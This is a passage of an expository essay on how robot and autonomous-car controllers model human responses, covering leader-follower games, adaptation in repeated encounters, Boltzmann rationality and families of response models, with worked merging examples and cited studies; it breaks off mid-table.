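# Robot control with several models of how a person may respond

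## How a robot uses a prediction of human behaviour

Human-robot interaction is the study of robots that share a space or a task with people, such as automated cars in mixed traffic or robot arms that hand parts to a worker. The outcome of the robot's action depends on what the people nearby do next, so its controller, the program that turns sensor readings into commands, needs a prediction of their behaviour. That prediction usually comes from a response model, a rule inside the controller that predicts what a person will do given the situation and the robot's actions. *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (Markkula and Dogar, 2022) lists other uses for models of people: imitating human skill, inferring hidden states such as attention, and testing robots in simulation.

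Many controllers use a single model of how people respond, which the designers fix in advance. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) say that relying on any single model of people is "bound to fail". They want the robot to keep several models and revise its estimates during the interaction. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how a controller uses its response model, which a simple traffic example can illustrate.

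### A merge

An autonomous car is on a ramp that will soon end, and a human driver is approaching from a little way behind in the lane it has to join. The car can move over now, ahead of the driver, or let the driver pass. If it moves over, the driver may brake to leave room, keep the same speed, or accelerate to close the gap. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) found that their car would merge in front of people to slow them down. The optimisation produced this manoeuvre without anyone programming it.

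To plan a merge, a controller needs the scene in numbers. The state, s, holds what the controller tracks at one instant: for Sagheb and colleagues, the position and heading of both cars. The actions are a_R for the robot car and a_H for the human driver, each a steering angle and an acceleration. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state, s', from the present one:

s' = f(s, a_R, a_H)

*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the ramp example further. Each vehicle follows a set path, so its state is just its distance along the path and its speed, and its action is its acceleration. The function f then does little more than update speed from acceleration and position from speed. The hard part is a_H, the human driver's acceleration, because f needs a value for it and the robot car does not choose it.

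A reward is a number assigned to each state according to what the designer wants. The merging car might earn reward for distance covered and for keeping clear of the other vehicle, with weights that set the trade-off between speed and safety. The driver also has a reward, but the car does not have access to it. Some engineers use costs instead, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Some make safety a constraint instead of weighing it against speed. For example, Qi and colleagues penalise departures from the desired speed but require every plan to keep a minimum distance between the cars.

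The planning horizon is how far ahead the controller adds up reward. If it is very short, the car may never merge, because moving over takes effort and adds risk immediately, while the reward comes only once the car is travelling in the lane. A long horizon requires more computation and relies on predictions of what the driver will do several seconds ahead. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) uses two horizons. A detailed planner covers 0.5 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, and a coarser one, with simplified vehicle motion, covers 5 seconds in steps of 0.5 seconds. The detailed planner uses the coarser one's estimate of how the encounter will turn out as a reward on its last state.

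### Planning again at every step

Few controllers carry out a whole plan. In receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans several steps, carries out the first, observes the new state, and plans again, so the planning horizon moves forward with each step. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) describes a robot that uses this loop and also computes the probability of a collision from the person's predicted actions.

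Replanning can help a robot compensate for a crude model of how a person will respond. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) summarises an online experiment in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles together with a robot avatar. The robot's model assumed that the person wanted exactly what the robot wanted and would follow the best joint plan. When the robot kept to its original plan, people who had a different plan in mind had to adapt to it. When the robot used the same model but computed a new joint plan each time the person reached a target, the pair finished significantly faster.

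A wrong response model can still work well enough if mistakes do little harm and the robot replans soon enough to correct them. Mistakes are harder to correct in a merge. Once the car is halfway into the lane, a new plan starts from a bad position, and options that would have been safe two seconds earlier may be gone. Markkula and Dogar argue that the detail a model needs also depends on the task. For plain car-following, typical ranges of speed and braking may be nearly enough, but for merging a model probably has to reproduce drivers' goals, their signals, and their willingness to make room for others.

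### The response model inside the plan

In what Fisac and colleagues call the "pipeline" approach, software first predicts the human car's path. The planner then treats that car as a moving obstacle whose path nothing can change, and looks for a way around it. This makes robot cars timid and sometimes unsafe. Dragan describes cars that never manage to merge on a highway or that get stuck at a four-way stop. If the software predicts, on the ramp, that the human driver will keep the same speed, the planner cannot find a plan that creates a gap, because the prediction does not depend on the plan.

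A response model g removes that restriction by taking the car's plan as an input. Write A_R for a complete plan, the list of the car's actions from now to the horizon, and A_H for the matching list of the driver's actions. The model predicts A_H = g(s, A_R). With R_R for the robot's total reward over the horizon, Sagheb and colleagues state the robot's problem as:

choose A_R to maximise R_R(s, A_R, g(s, A_R))

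The planner proposes a plan, g predicts the driver's response, and f computes the sequence of states that results from both. The plan's score is the sum of the rewards of those states. The planner repeats this for other plans, or improves the plan step by step, and keeps the best. If g predicts that the driver will brake when the car moves over, merging scores well and the car merges. Sagheb and colleagues use the word "influence" for robot behaviour that changes what the person does and raises the robot's own reward, as merging does here.

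How people respond to an autonomous car depends on what the car does, so a prediction that ignores the car's behaviour misses a real influence on theirs. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) used data from a driving simulator to fit linear rules that give the human driver's behaviour as a function of the autonomous car's. The drivers' responses differed significantly according to whether the car yielded, refused to yield, or responded to them.

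However, a planner with g inside its search favours plans for which g predicts a convenient reply, including plans for which g is wrong to predict one. A pipeline planner encounters bad predictions only by chance, whereas a planner that optimises over a bad g will tend to choose plans for which g is wrong.

### The leader-follower model

The usual way to define g comes from game theory. In a leader-follower model, or Stackelberg game, the robot moves first and the person chooses the reply that maximises their own reward. If R_H is the driver's total reward, g(s, A_R) is the A_H that maximises R_H(s, A_R, A_H). This nests one optimisation inside another, because the controller must first work out the driver's best reply to each plan the car considers.

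A toy version has two choices on each side and invented rewards.

| | Driver yields | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges now | car 3, driver 1 | car −10, driver −10 |
| Car waits | car 1, driver 0 | car 0, driver 2 |

If the car merges, the driver compares 1 for yielding with −10 for holding speed, and yields. If the car waits, the driver compares 0 for yielding with 2 for holding speed, and holds speed. The controller therefore predicts a value of 3 for the car from merging and 0 from waiting, so the car merges. This decision depends on the driver's −10. A driver who feels sure that the car will back off may instead value holding speed at 2, and then the car gets −10 rather than the predicted 3.

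The car's best action depends on the driver's, which depends on the car's, and so on without end. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) gives this regress as the reason for fixing an order of play. Dragan adds that the full game, in which each side anticipates the other, takes too much computation and, when the two rewards differ, has many equilibria, with no way to tell which one the person is using. The full game also poorly describes how people make everyday decisions. The leader-follower model needs only the driver's reward, R_H, which can be estimated with inverse reinforcement learning, a known method that finds a reward that would explain recorded driving.

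The approach is still widely used. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) lists Stackelberg games among the usual formulations for on-ramp merging, and *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a controller that can act as leader or follower. When the follower has several equally good replies, that controller selects the one that is best for the leader. This is a textbook convention, but it is optimistic on a road.

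Fisac and colleagues object to treating the driver as a pure follower, who takes the car's future path as settled and never tries to change it. A real driver may well accelerate to make the car give up. The follower must also see the car's plan or predict it exactly, which they consider hardly realistic beyond very short horizons, and the resulting cars can be undesirably aggressive. In their own long-range planner, the driver reacts at each step only to the car's current action. Actions that serve the driver better are more likely, but worse ones remain possible. Although probabilistic, this is still a fixed model, meaning a single response model that assumes the person always reacts to the same robot behaviour in the same way. Drivers who meet the same car repeatedly do not react so consistently.

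### Indirect control

The car can command its own acceleration but not the driver's, so in control theory the two together form an underactuated system. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) defines a system as fully actuated if, for every acceleration one might want from it, some command produces that acceleration, and as underactuated otherwise. A two-link arm with a motor only at the elbow is underactuated, and so is a person in mid-jump, whose many muscles cannot change the path of the body's centre of mass.

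In the merge, the car sets its own acceleration and can influence the driver's only by moving to where the driver is likely to brake in response. If g gives the driver's response to each single action by the car, substituting it into the dynamics gives s' = f(s, a_R, g(s, a_R)), in which the driver's action is no longer a separate input. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, modelled driving in this form and found it more efficient than treating the person as a moving obstacle.

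Tedrake points out that underactuation is a property of the mathematical model, so one model of a robot can be underactuated while another is not. The same applies when the model includes a person. The crude model in the puzzle experiment treated the person as a few extra joints for the robot to move, so in that model the robot controlled everything. Dragan also describes a handover task with a more modest assumption, that people grasp an object in whatever way is comfortable at that moment, without thinking about where they will put it down. The robot influenced the person's grip, without controlling it directly, by holding the object so that the comfortable grip would also work well for putting it down.

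The comparison with a missing motor is limited because engineers can write down and measure the mechanics of an unpowered shoulder joint, while g may not describe the driver's behaviour correctly.

### What the controller does not know

Three different kinds of ignorance can make g wrong, and a formula from Qi and colleagues separates two of them. When the cars are close, their simulated driver accelerates on average by

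K (v_R + θ Δv − v_H)

where v_R and v_H are the speeds of the robot car and the human's car, Δv is a fixed speed difference, and K sets how briskly the driver reacts. The number θ is −1 for a cautious driver, who aims to go slower than the car and let it in, and +1 for an aggressive one, who aims to go faster. Suppose that both vehicles are doing 25 metres per second, with Δv at 3 metres per second and K at 0.5 per second. The cautious driver begins by braking at 1.5 metres per second squared and the aggressive driver by accelerating at the same rate. If the car holds its speed, a ten-metre gap grows after four seconds to about 17 metres in one case and shrinks to about 3 in the other.

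Observing a person can reduce the robot's uncertainty about θ, which represents the type of person they are. Even a driver whose type is known does not respond identically every time, so Qi and colleagues add random scatter around the average response, with standard deviation σ. Further observation does not remove this scatter, which also makes the evidence about θ less clear. An acceleration of zero fits both types of driver equally well, and an aggressive driver will occasionally brake.

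The formula keeps θ at one value throughout, so it leaves out how the person will change. Adaptation, meaning a lasting change in how the person responds caused by experience with the robot, would change θ. A driver who has let the car in ten times may refuse the eleventh time. Past observations then become misleading, and the more of them that favour "cautious", the longer the controller may take to notice the change. Sagheb and colleagues include this change in the dynamics, so that the car's current action affects how the driver responds later.

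Engineers developed two ways to control uncertain systems long before they considered drivers. Robust control uses one fixed action rule that works acceptably across a set of possible behaviours. Adaptive control changes the rule as data arrive.

Robust control and adaptation work well together. In a textbook example from *Adaptive Control*, Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) use a lightly damped system whose natural frequency drops from 1 to 0.6 radians per second partway through the run. A conventional controller tuned to the original frequency performs badly after the drop. A robust controller is slightly slower before the drop but still performs acceptably after it. Adding adaptation to the conventional controller restores its original performance after a delay, but leaves a residual oscillation because the model it estimates is simpler than the real system. Adding the same adaptation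 to the robust controller avoids this oscillation and makes the transition gentler. Landau and colleagues advise doing the robust design first.

On the ramp, a robust car leaves room for an aggressive driver, so it will often wait when it could have gone. An adaptive car watches how the driver responds and goes if the response is favourable. While it is adapting, though, it acts on an estimate that may be wrong, and the merge can end before it has finished adapting. Adaptive control also rests on what Landau and colleagues call its fundamental hypothesis, that for every possible value of the system's parameters, some setting of the controller meets the specification. An engineer can check this for a motor by measuring the range of loads, but for a driver, somebody has to decide beforehand which behaviours count as possible.

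## Why a single fixed model fails

When a robot's model predicts that a driver will brake but the driver accelerates to close the gap, the model may be wrong about drivers in general. It may also be right about most drivers but wrong about this one, or it may have been right about this driver until repeated encounters with the car changed how the driver responds. A single wrong prediction isn't enough to tell these cases apart. The first requires a better model, the second a way to distinguish between drivers, and the third a way to track changes in the same driver over time.

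In every case the planner adds to the damage, because it tends to choose plans for which the model is wrong.

### A model that was wrong from the start

Suppose a car can merge in ten ways, each with a true value of 1. Errors in the response model lead the planner to value five of them at 2 and the other five at 0. The errors average to zero, so a test for bias would not detect them. But the planner always picks a merge with a predicted value of 2, so every merge the car makes turns out worse than predicted.

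A model fitted to how people drive around each other can be wrong about how they drive around a driverless car. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used recordings from Waymo's driverless cars to compare how closely people cut in ahead of a Waymo and ahead of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo (706 cases) and 9.57 metres in front of a human-driven car (3,172 cases). The difference was similar when they included only cases in which the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 kilometres per hour. They recommend that planners calibrated on human traffic add a buffer of at least two metres.

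A planner could amplify the effect of this error. If the planner is rewarded for keeping up with traffic, it will favour the shortest following distance at which the model predicts that nobody will cut in. However, some drivers will cut in on a driverless car at that distance.

The shorter gaps are not necessarily more dangerous. The median driver who cut in on a Waymo was going 6.9 kilometres per hour faster than it, and a short gap is safer when the car in front is pulling away. Alhuraish and colleagues instead read the speed difference as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo to accommodate them. Gaps under five metres were also rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9.1% of cases against 14.4%. Waymos tend to leave more room ahead of them than human drivers do, which may also affect where people cut in.

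Some errors in a model do no harm. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot that receives orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot uses the orders to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of an outcome, then takes the action that scores best on those estimates, even if the person ordered something else. To make the estimates, it needs a figure for how error-prone the person is.

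If the robot uses the weights that make the observed orders most probable, a wrong figure for how rational the person is multiplies every weight by the same factor. This doesn't change the ranking of actions, so the robot acts as it would have with the right figure. A robot that averages over all possible weights, which is the best method when the model is correct, lacks this protection. Leaving out a feature that the person cares about was more harmful. In simulations, a robot with missing features could do worse than one that obeyed every order. Irrelevant extra features did no lasting harm.

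The same distinction applies to merging in traffic. Merging may still be the best plan if the model predicts slightly harder braking than the driver applies, but a model that leaves out how much some drivers dislike letting anyone in can rank the plans in the wrong order.

### A model that fits only some people

In the toy merge of the previous section, merging was worth 3 to the car if the driver yielded and −10 if the driver held speed, while waiting was worth 0. If a fraction p of drivers yield, merging is worth on average

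3p − 10(1 − p) = 13p − 10

Merging has a positive average payoff only if p, the probability that a driver yields, is above 10/13, or about 77%. Suppose that 70% of drivers yield. A fixed model that predicts the most common response is right about most drivers, but the car then merges every time. Its average payoff is −0.9, which is worse than if it never merged.

A designer could have the model predict that each driver yields with a probability of 70%. The car would then always wait and score 0, which avoids the bad outcomes but misses the chance to merge ahead of the majority who would yield. A car that could tell the two kinds of driver apart beforehand would merge only ahead of those who yield and score 2.1 on average.

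A mismatch between the model and the driver is more dangerous when the planner can choose among more finely varied plans. If the model assumes that the driver will yield, the planner leaves only as much room as a yielding driver needs, without the extra margin that would protect everyone if the driver did not yield.

An experiment on teaching suggests how much people vary even with the same instructions. Milli and Dragan (2019, *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*) reused data from sixty people who moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants played only for points. Others knew that another person would learn the rules by watching their route, and they tended to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles.

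Milli and Dragan then had two simulated robots guess the rules from these routes. The "literal" robot assumed that the person was playing for points. The "pedagogic" robot assumed that the person was teaching, and so drew stronger conclusions from the route. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were only playing, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach.

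Milli and Dragan simulated people who all behaved like the average person trying to teach, choosing half their moves as a teacher would and half as a player would. The pedagogic robot guessed the rules correctly 97% of the time. When the simulated people varied as much as the real ones did, its accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. Testing the pedagogic robot only against the average person would have missed most of its loss in accuracy.

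### A person who changes

If the rewards are the same and a driver yields with probability 0.95 at the first merge, but each merge lowers that probability by 0.05, the expected reward for merging is 2.35 at the first encounter and 0.40 at the fourth. From the fifth encounter on, merging is worse than waiting. A car with a fixed model keeps merging anyway, and by the twelfth encounter the expected reward for merging is −4.80.

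The car causes this decline by merging every time, as its model favours, which gives the driver the most practice at countering the manoeuvre the plan depends on. A planner that treats each encounter as a separate problem does not account for this effect.

Sagheb and colleagues looked for such a decline in people who met the same simulated car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, in varying order. The car used the leader-follower model and planned each encounter as a new game. Its reward at each moment was

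r_R = −v_H − 10 (if there is a collision)

where v_H is the speed of the person's car along the road. The car therefore gained by slowing the person down. It assumed that the person wanted the reverse:

r_H = v_H − 10 (if off the road) − 100 (if there is a collision)

This matched the score that participants saw on the screen, so the car had a good estimate of what people were trying to achieve.

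The 45 online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter and then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. The 10 in-person participants used a steering wheel and pedals, and Sagheb and colleagues measured how far they got along the road. These participants first practised without the autonomous car until they consistently reached expert-level scores, so that ordinary improvement at driving would not affect the results.

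Online participants passed the car more often in the last encounter than in the first, and in-person participants got further. The table gives the tests comparing these two encounters, where a negative value means that the measure rose.

| Road | Online: choosing to pass | In person: distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Z = −4.583, p < .001 | t(9) = −2.4, p < .05 |
| Intersection | Z = −3.838, p < .001 | t(9) = −3.1, p < .05 |
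| Roundabout | Z = −1.155, p = .248 | t(9) = −5.6, p < .001 |
| All three | Z = −5.798, p < .001 | t(29) = −5.952, p < .001 |

The exception is the online roundabout, where the change was not significant. People there rarely yielded even at the beginning, perhaps, as Sagheb and colleagues suggest, because they thought they had the right of way. The model was therefore wrong from the start, and yielding had little room to decline further. Yet the in-person result for the roundabout was the strongest of the three. The two measures may explain the difference, since someone who passes the car every time can still learn to slow down less while passing.

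The combined in-person test is weaker than it looks because it treats 30 pairs of measurements from 10 people as independent. The separate tests for each road don't have this problem, and their results all go in the same direction. A more serious problem is that nobody drove 36 times beside a car that used a different model, or beside one that wasn't programmed to slow them down. Some of the change could therefore come from getting used to driving near any other car.

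Still, a wrong estimate of what people wanted can't easily explain the result, since their goal was on the screen throughout. Their idea of the car probably changed instead. People who have seen it push in several times can learn that it also avoids collisions, and that they gain by passing it. Sagheb and colleagues conclude that online participants came to ignore the car's manoeuvres, while in-person drivers learned to anticipate and avoid them. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which robots quickly lost their influence in a simple repeated driving task.

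### When the machine learns too

The car in the driving study used the same method in every encounter. When a machine also learns, the behaviour people settle on can depend on how it learns. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) showed this in three online experiments with 20 people each, reported in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*.

The participant moved a cursor from side to side to set a number h, while the machine set a number m. A bar on the screen showed the participant's current cost, with instructions to keep it as small as possible. The participant could not see m. The costs were

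c_H = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

c_M = m²/2 + h² − hm

for the person and the machine respectively. These goals are neither identical nor opposed.

In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly adjusted m to lower its own cost, by the rule

new m = m − α(m − h)

where α is the learning rate. Each person met seven values of α in random order. At α = 0 the machine does not learn, and m stays at −0.2. To find the person's best reply, set the slope of c_H with respect to h to zero, which gives h = m/3 − 2/15 = −0.2. The person's cost is then 0.144. Since m = h is also the machine's best reply, neither side can gain by changing its number alone. Game theorists call such a point a Nash equilibrium.

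At α = 1 the rule reduces to m = h, so the machine copies the person at every update. Putting m = h into the person's cost gives

c_H = 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

which is lowest at h = 0.2, where the cost is 0.08. A faster learning rate therefore moves the person's best action from −0.2 to +0.2 and nearly halves their cost, while the machine's cost stays at 0.02. The person now leads and the machine follows, the reverse of the order that the merging car assumed.

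The participants behaved much as this calculation predicts. When the machine did not learn, their actions differed significantly from the second point but not from the first. The reverse was true when it learned at the fastest rate. With 20 people, finding no significant difference is only moderate evidence that the actions matched a point, but they clearly shifted from the first point to the second.

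In the second experiment, the machine used pairs of trials to estimate how the person responded to changes in m, then adopted the best rule given that estimate. The person adjusted in turn, and this repeated for ten rounds. In theory, this process ends where each side has a correct estimate of the other's response. People's response rules shifted significantly towards that point, but their actions did not.

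In the third experiment, the machine used a rule m = Lh and tuned the slope L to reduce its own cost, without estimating what the person wanted. Under this rule, the part of the person's cost that is proportional to h is (2/15 − 22L/75)h. This term is zero at L = 5/11, so the person's best action there is 0, which is also the action that minimizes the machine's cost. Over ten rounds, people's actions moved significantly towards 0, and the machine's final cost did not differ significantly from its minimum.

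The costs in this table follow from the two formulas at the points that theory predicts.

| How the machine learns | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies the person at once | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimates the person's responses | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Tunes its own rule | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

This becomes a practical problem when an engineer collects data with one controller and then installs another. A model fitted to the people in the first row would predict −0.2, which has the wrong sign for the second row. The prediction is wrong even though nobody's goal has changed and the data were accurate when the engineer collected them.

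Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025) later published the work under the same title in *Scientific Reports*. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) followed up on the first experiment in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* and found that the outcome also depends on what cost information people see. A new dashboard could therefore make a response model inaccurate, just as a new controller could.

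### Driverless cars on public roads

Evidence from real roads suggests that people change, but it is not firm. Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps in the Waymo recordings. Drivers may exploit a car they know will yield, or they may have adjusted, without thinking about it, to a car that brakes smoothly and reliably. Either would be adaptation, but the recordings last only about nine seconds each, too short to show whether these drivers ever behaved differently. Alhuraish and colleagues also cite a field experiment, published by Soni and colleagues in 2022, in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they interacted with an automated vehicle.

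InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* reports on a video in which a driver says she goes first at stop signs, even without the right of way, because Waymos usually wait. One video doesn't show how common this exploitation is, but it does show that anyone who has watched the cars for a while could work out the same tactic.

Waymo's cars have also changed. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the company has been trying to make its formerly very polite cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. One pedestrian was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front, and he concluded that the company had changed the programming. A model of how people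 respond to the older, more polite cars may already be out of date, for the same reason as in the cursor experiments.

Not everyone becomes bolder around automated vehicles. In the survey in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025), pedestrians gave more cautious answers about automated vehicles than about manual ones in two of three scenarios. The third scenario may be an exception because pedestrians believe automated vehicles follow traffic rules more strictly. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour on the street, but they give reason to doubt that designers could fix an old model with one correction for everybody, such as a two-metre buffer.

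### Is a single model "bound to fail"?

Sagheb and colleagues make the claim about "any single human model", but elsewhere in the paper they say they want to avoid a "single, pre-specified human model". The second version is easier to defend because a single model can adapt to the person. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026), a robot that assisted wrist movements used one formula for the person's goals and re-estimated the formula's parameters as the two moved together. The estimates settled in about 20 seconds for a typical participant, and the robot could follow people who switched between active and passive. Because its parameters can vary, the formula amounts to a family of models rather than one fixed model.

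Even for fixed models, the driving study supports a weaker claim than "bound to fail". It tested one such model in a task where, collisions aside, the car gained exactly what the person lost, so participants had good reason to find a way around it. When people and robots share a goal, the changes in people's behavior that come with experience may well help the robot. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), which first reported the experiment, had the narrower hypothesis that this car's influence would decrease and that drivers would yield less often. In the 2025 paper, the hypothesis for the same experiment is that "existing approaches" will fail.

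The online half of the study is also weak evidence about actual driving. Choosing "pass" from a menu takes no skill, and people lost only points when they crashed, so they may have experimented more freely than they would on a road. The in-person drivers make the result more convincing, but they too were in a simulator.

A stronger objection comes from the teaching experiment, in which the simpler robot held up better. Milli and Dragan first proved a general result for tasks with a shared payoff U. Write H0 and R0 for the literal person and robot, and H1 and R1 for the pedagogic ones. Then

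U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The first step holds because R1 is the best partner for H1. The middle step holds because a person who teaches does at least as well with the literal robot as a person who doesn't. The last step holds because R0 is the best partner for H0. So mistaking a teacher for a player is never worse than mistaking a player for a teacher.

The literal robot did even better with real people. It was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot even with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. The literal robot's model of those people was wrong, and the pedagogic model predicted their moves better. Allowing for people who only partly teach improved the pedagogic robot's predictions further, but not its guesses about people's objectives. Variation between people explains only about ten percentage points of its shortfall in accuracy, and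 Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to other, unknown ways that people depart from the model.

They also give an example, easily translated into traffic, of how a better predictor can be worse at inference. Among nine drivers, three are cautious, of whom two brake and one holds speed. The other six are aggressive, of whom two hold speed and four accelerate. Model A has these frequencies exactly right. Model B swaps the two figures for aggressive drivers, so that two thirds of them hold speed. Model A therefore predicts behaviour much better. Suppose the robot sees a driver hold speed and must guess the driver's type, having assumed that both types are equally likely. Model A gives even odds, while model B gives two to one for aggressive. Two of the three drivers who held speed were aggressive, so model B is closer. Its error happens to cancel the robot's mistaken assumption that both types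 are equally common.

These results undermine the idea that a more realistic model always makes a better robot. They are weaker support for using a fixed model in repeated driving, because in the grid task the person and the robot wanted the same thing and the robot only had to guess a rule. People gained nothing by outwitting the robot, and none of them met it 36 times.

The cursor experiments give evidence both for and against using a single model. A fixed prediction of the person's action fails as soon as the machine's way of learning changes. But one rule, that people minimise their own cost given how the machine responds to them, gave good predictions throughout. A single model can stay accurate when behaviour changes a great deal if it describes what people want and what they are reacting to. However, Chasnov and colleagues set the participants' costs themselves, which nobody can do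 for other drivers on the road.

A fixed model can therefore be good enough where its errors don't change how the robot ranks its plans, or where people gain nothing by responding differently. It is least safe where the robot succeeds at the person's expense and the two will meet again. Few drivers will meet the same driverless car every morning, but the cars in a fleet generally run the same software, so a driver who has learned how one behaves knows how to treat the rest.

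## Building the family of response models

A designer can replace a single fixed model with a family of models, which is the set of response models that the controller treats as possible. The family can be a finite list or a range of parameter values. The controller can learn from observation which member of the family fits a driver, but it cannot learn a response that every member rules out.

### A finite list

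The smallest useful family has two models. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025), the robot assumes that the person acts as either the leader or the follower in a Stackelberg game. It keeps a probability for each role and allows for the person switching roles in reaction to its plan. The designers write both roles by hand, and the robot estimates only which one applies. Neither role describes a driver who hasn't noticed the robot's car.

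In *FABRIC*, Görür, Rosman and colleagues (2021) describe factory workers by their expertise, stamina, attention and willingness to collaborate. Their robot works beside a person at a conveyor belt and chooses from a library of prepared decision policies according to its estimate of the worker's type. They argue that different people may require completely different strategies. Choosing a prepared policy is also quicker than learning a new one when the shift changes.

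*Dual-Agent Multiple-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds a finite set by pairing models of the person with settings of the robot. A patient steers a rehabilitation arm along one axis with two commands, and the robot handles the other axes. The patient also chooses how close the arm must get to each waypoint before it takes the next step. With a loose tolerance, the simulated patient decides quickly and gives the wrong command about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a tight tolerance. The robot can take a small or a large step along each of three axes, which gives eight settings and, with the two patient models, sixteen pairings. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, finds the settings that suit each kind of patient.

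Only two of these models describe people, and a tired patient who gets 40% of commands wrong matches neither. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a finite set may miss unusual preferences and suggest interpolating between its members. Their evidence for the pairing is thin. They compared controllers only in simulation and have not yet run the planned test on the physical arm. They also report no result that separates the benefit of matching robot to patient from the benefit of waiting at each waypoint.

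### One reward function, many drivers

A designer can get a whole range of response models from one reward function by varying how reliably the person pursues it. The usual formula is the noisy-rational, or Boltzmann, model:

P(a_H | s, a_R) = exp(β Q(s, a_R, a_H)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a_R, a))

Here Q is the total reward the person can expect after an action, and the sum runs over every action a available to them. When the rationality parameter β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, their choices approach the best reply of the leader-follower model.

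In the toy merge, yielding is worth 11 more to the driver than holding speed if the car merges, and 2 less if the car waits. The driver therefore yields with probability 1/(1 + e^(−11β)) when the car merges and 1/(1 + e^(2β)) when it waits.

| β | Driver yields if car merges | Driver yields if car waits | Car's average reward for merging | Car's average reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −3.50 | 0.50 |
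| 0.1 | 75% | 45% | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 40% | 1.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 27% | 2.95 | 0.27 |
| 1 | almost 100% | 12% | 3.00 | 0.12 |

All five rows use the same rewards, but the car should wait for the first two drivers and merge ahead of the other three. The best action changes at a β of about 0.13. This threshold applies only to this example, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

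With this kind of family, the designer supplies the reward function and the controller estimates β. But every driver in the table yields to a merging car at least half the time. A driver who is sure that the car will back off, and so values holding speed at 2, yields only 45% of the time at β = 0.2 and less often at higher β. To include that driver, the family also needs a range of reward weights. The robot in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) has parameters for both β and the reward function. The paper treats β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's movements, since a low estimate may mean either that the person is erratic or that the reward function is wrong.

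The formula also treats mistakes as random, while real mistakes often follow a pattern. A driver who always brakes late is predictable, but a model with a low β would predict braking at many different times. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) addresses this by assigning probabilities to whole policies instead of separate trajectories, so the robot can learn a person's habitual errors. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) makes a smaller change by letting β depend on the situation.

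A less obvious flaw is that the prediction depends on how the designer lists the options. If yielding and accelerating have equal reward, each gets a probability of one half. If the designer instead lists three slightly different ways of accelerating, the probability of yielding falls to one quarter, although nothing about the driver has changed. *LESS is More* (2020) proposes correcting this by accounting for how similar the options are to each other.

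### From objectives to behaviour

*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) combines a finite list with the Boltzmann formula. In its example, a robot and a person share a small grid with two broken devices. They must work together to repair each device, and the person must first fetch a component. The robot doesn't know whether the person would rather start with the left device or the right one, so it gives each objective a probability of one half.

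To predict how a cooperative person will behave, the designer needs to know what the robot will do, which depends on the prediction. You et al. avoid this circularity by temporarily assuming that the person also controls the robot and sees everything it sees. They calculate the value of every joint action under that assumption, apply the Boltzmann formula, and keep only the person's part of the result. They replace β with a temperature T, which works as its inverse, so a higher T means more erratic people. They then combine the models for the two objectives into one large model and compute the robot's best policy against it.

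Three of these policies were tested on simulated people, generated with T = 0.5, and on ten real people, who played eight rounds with each policy.

| T in the robot's model | Success with simulated people | Success with real people | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
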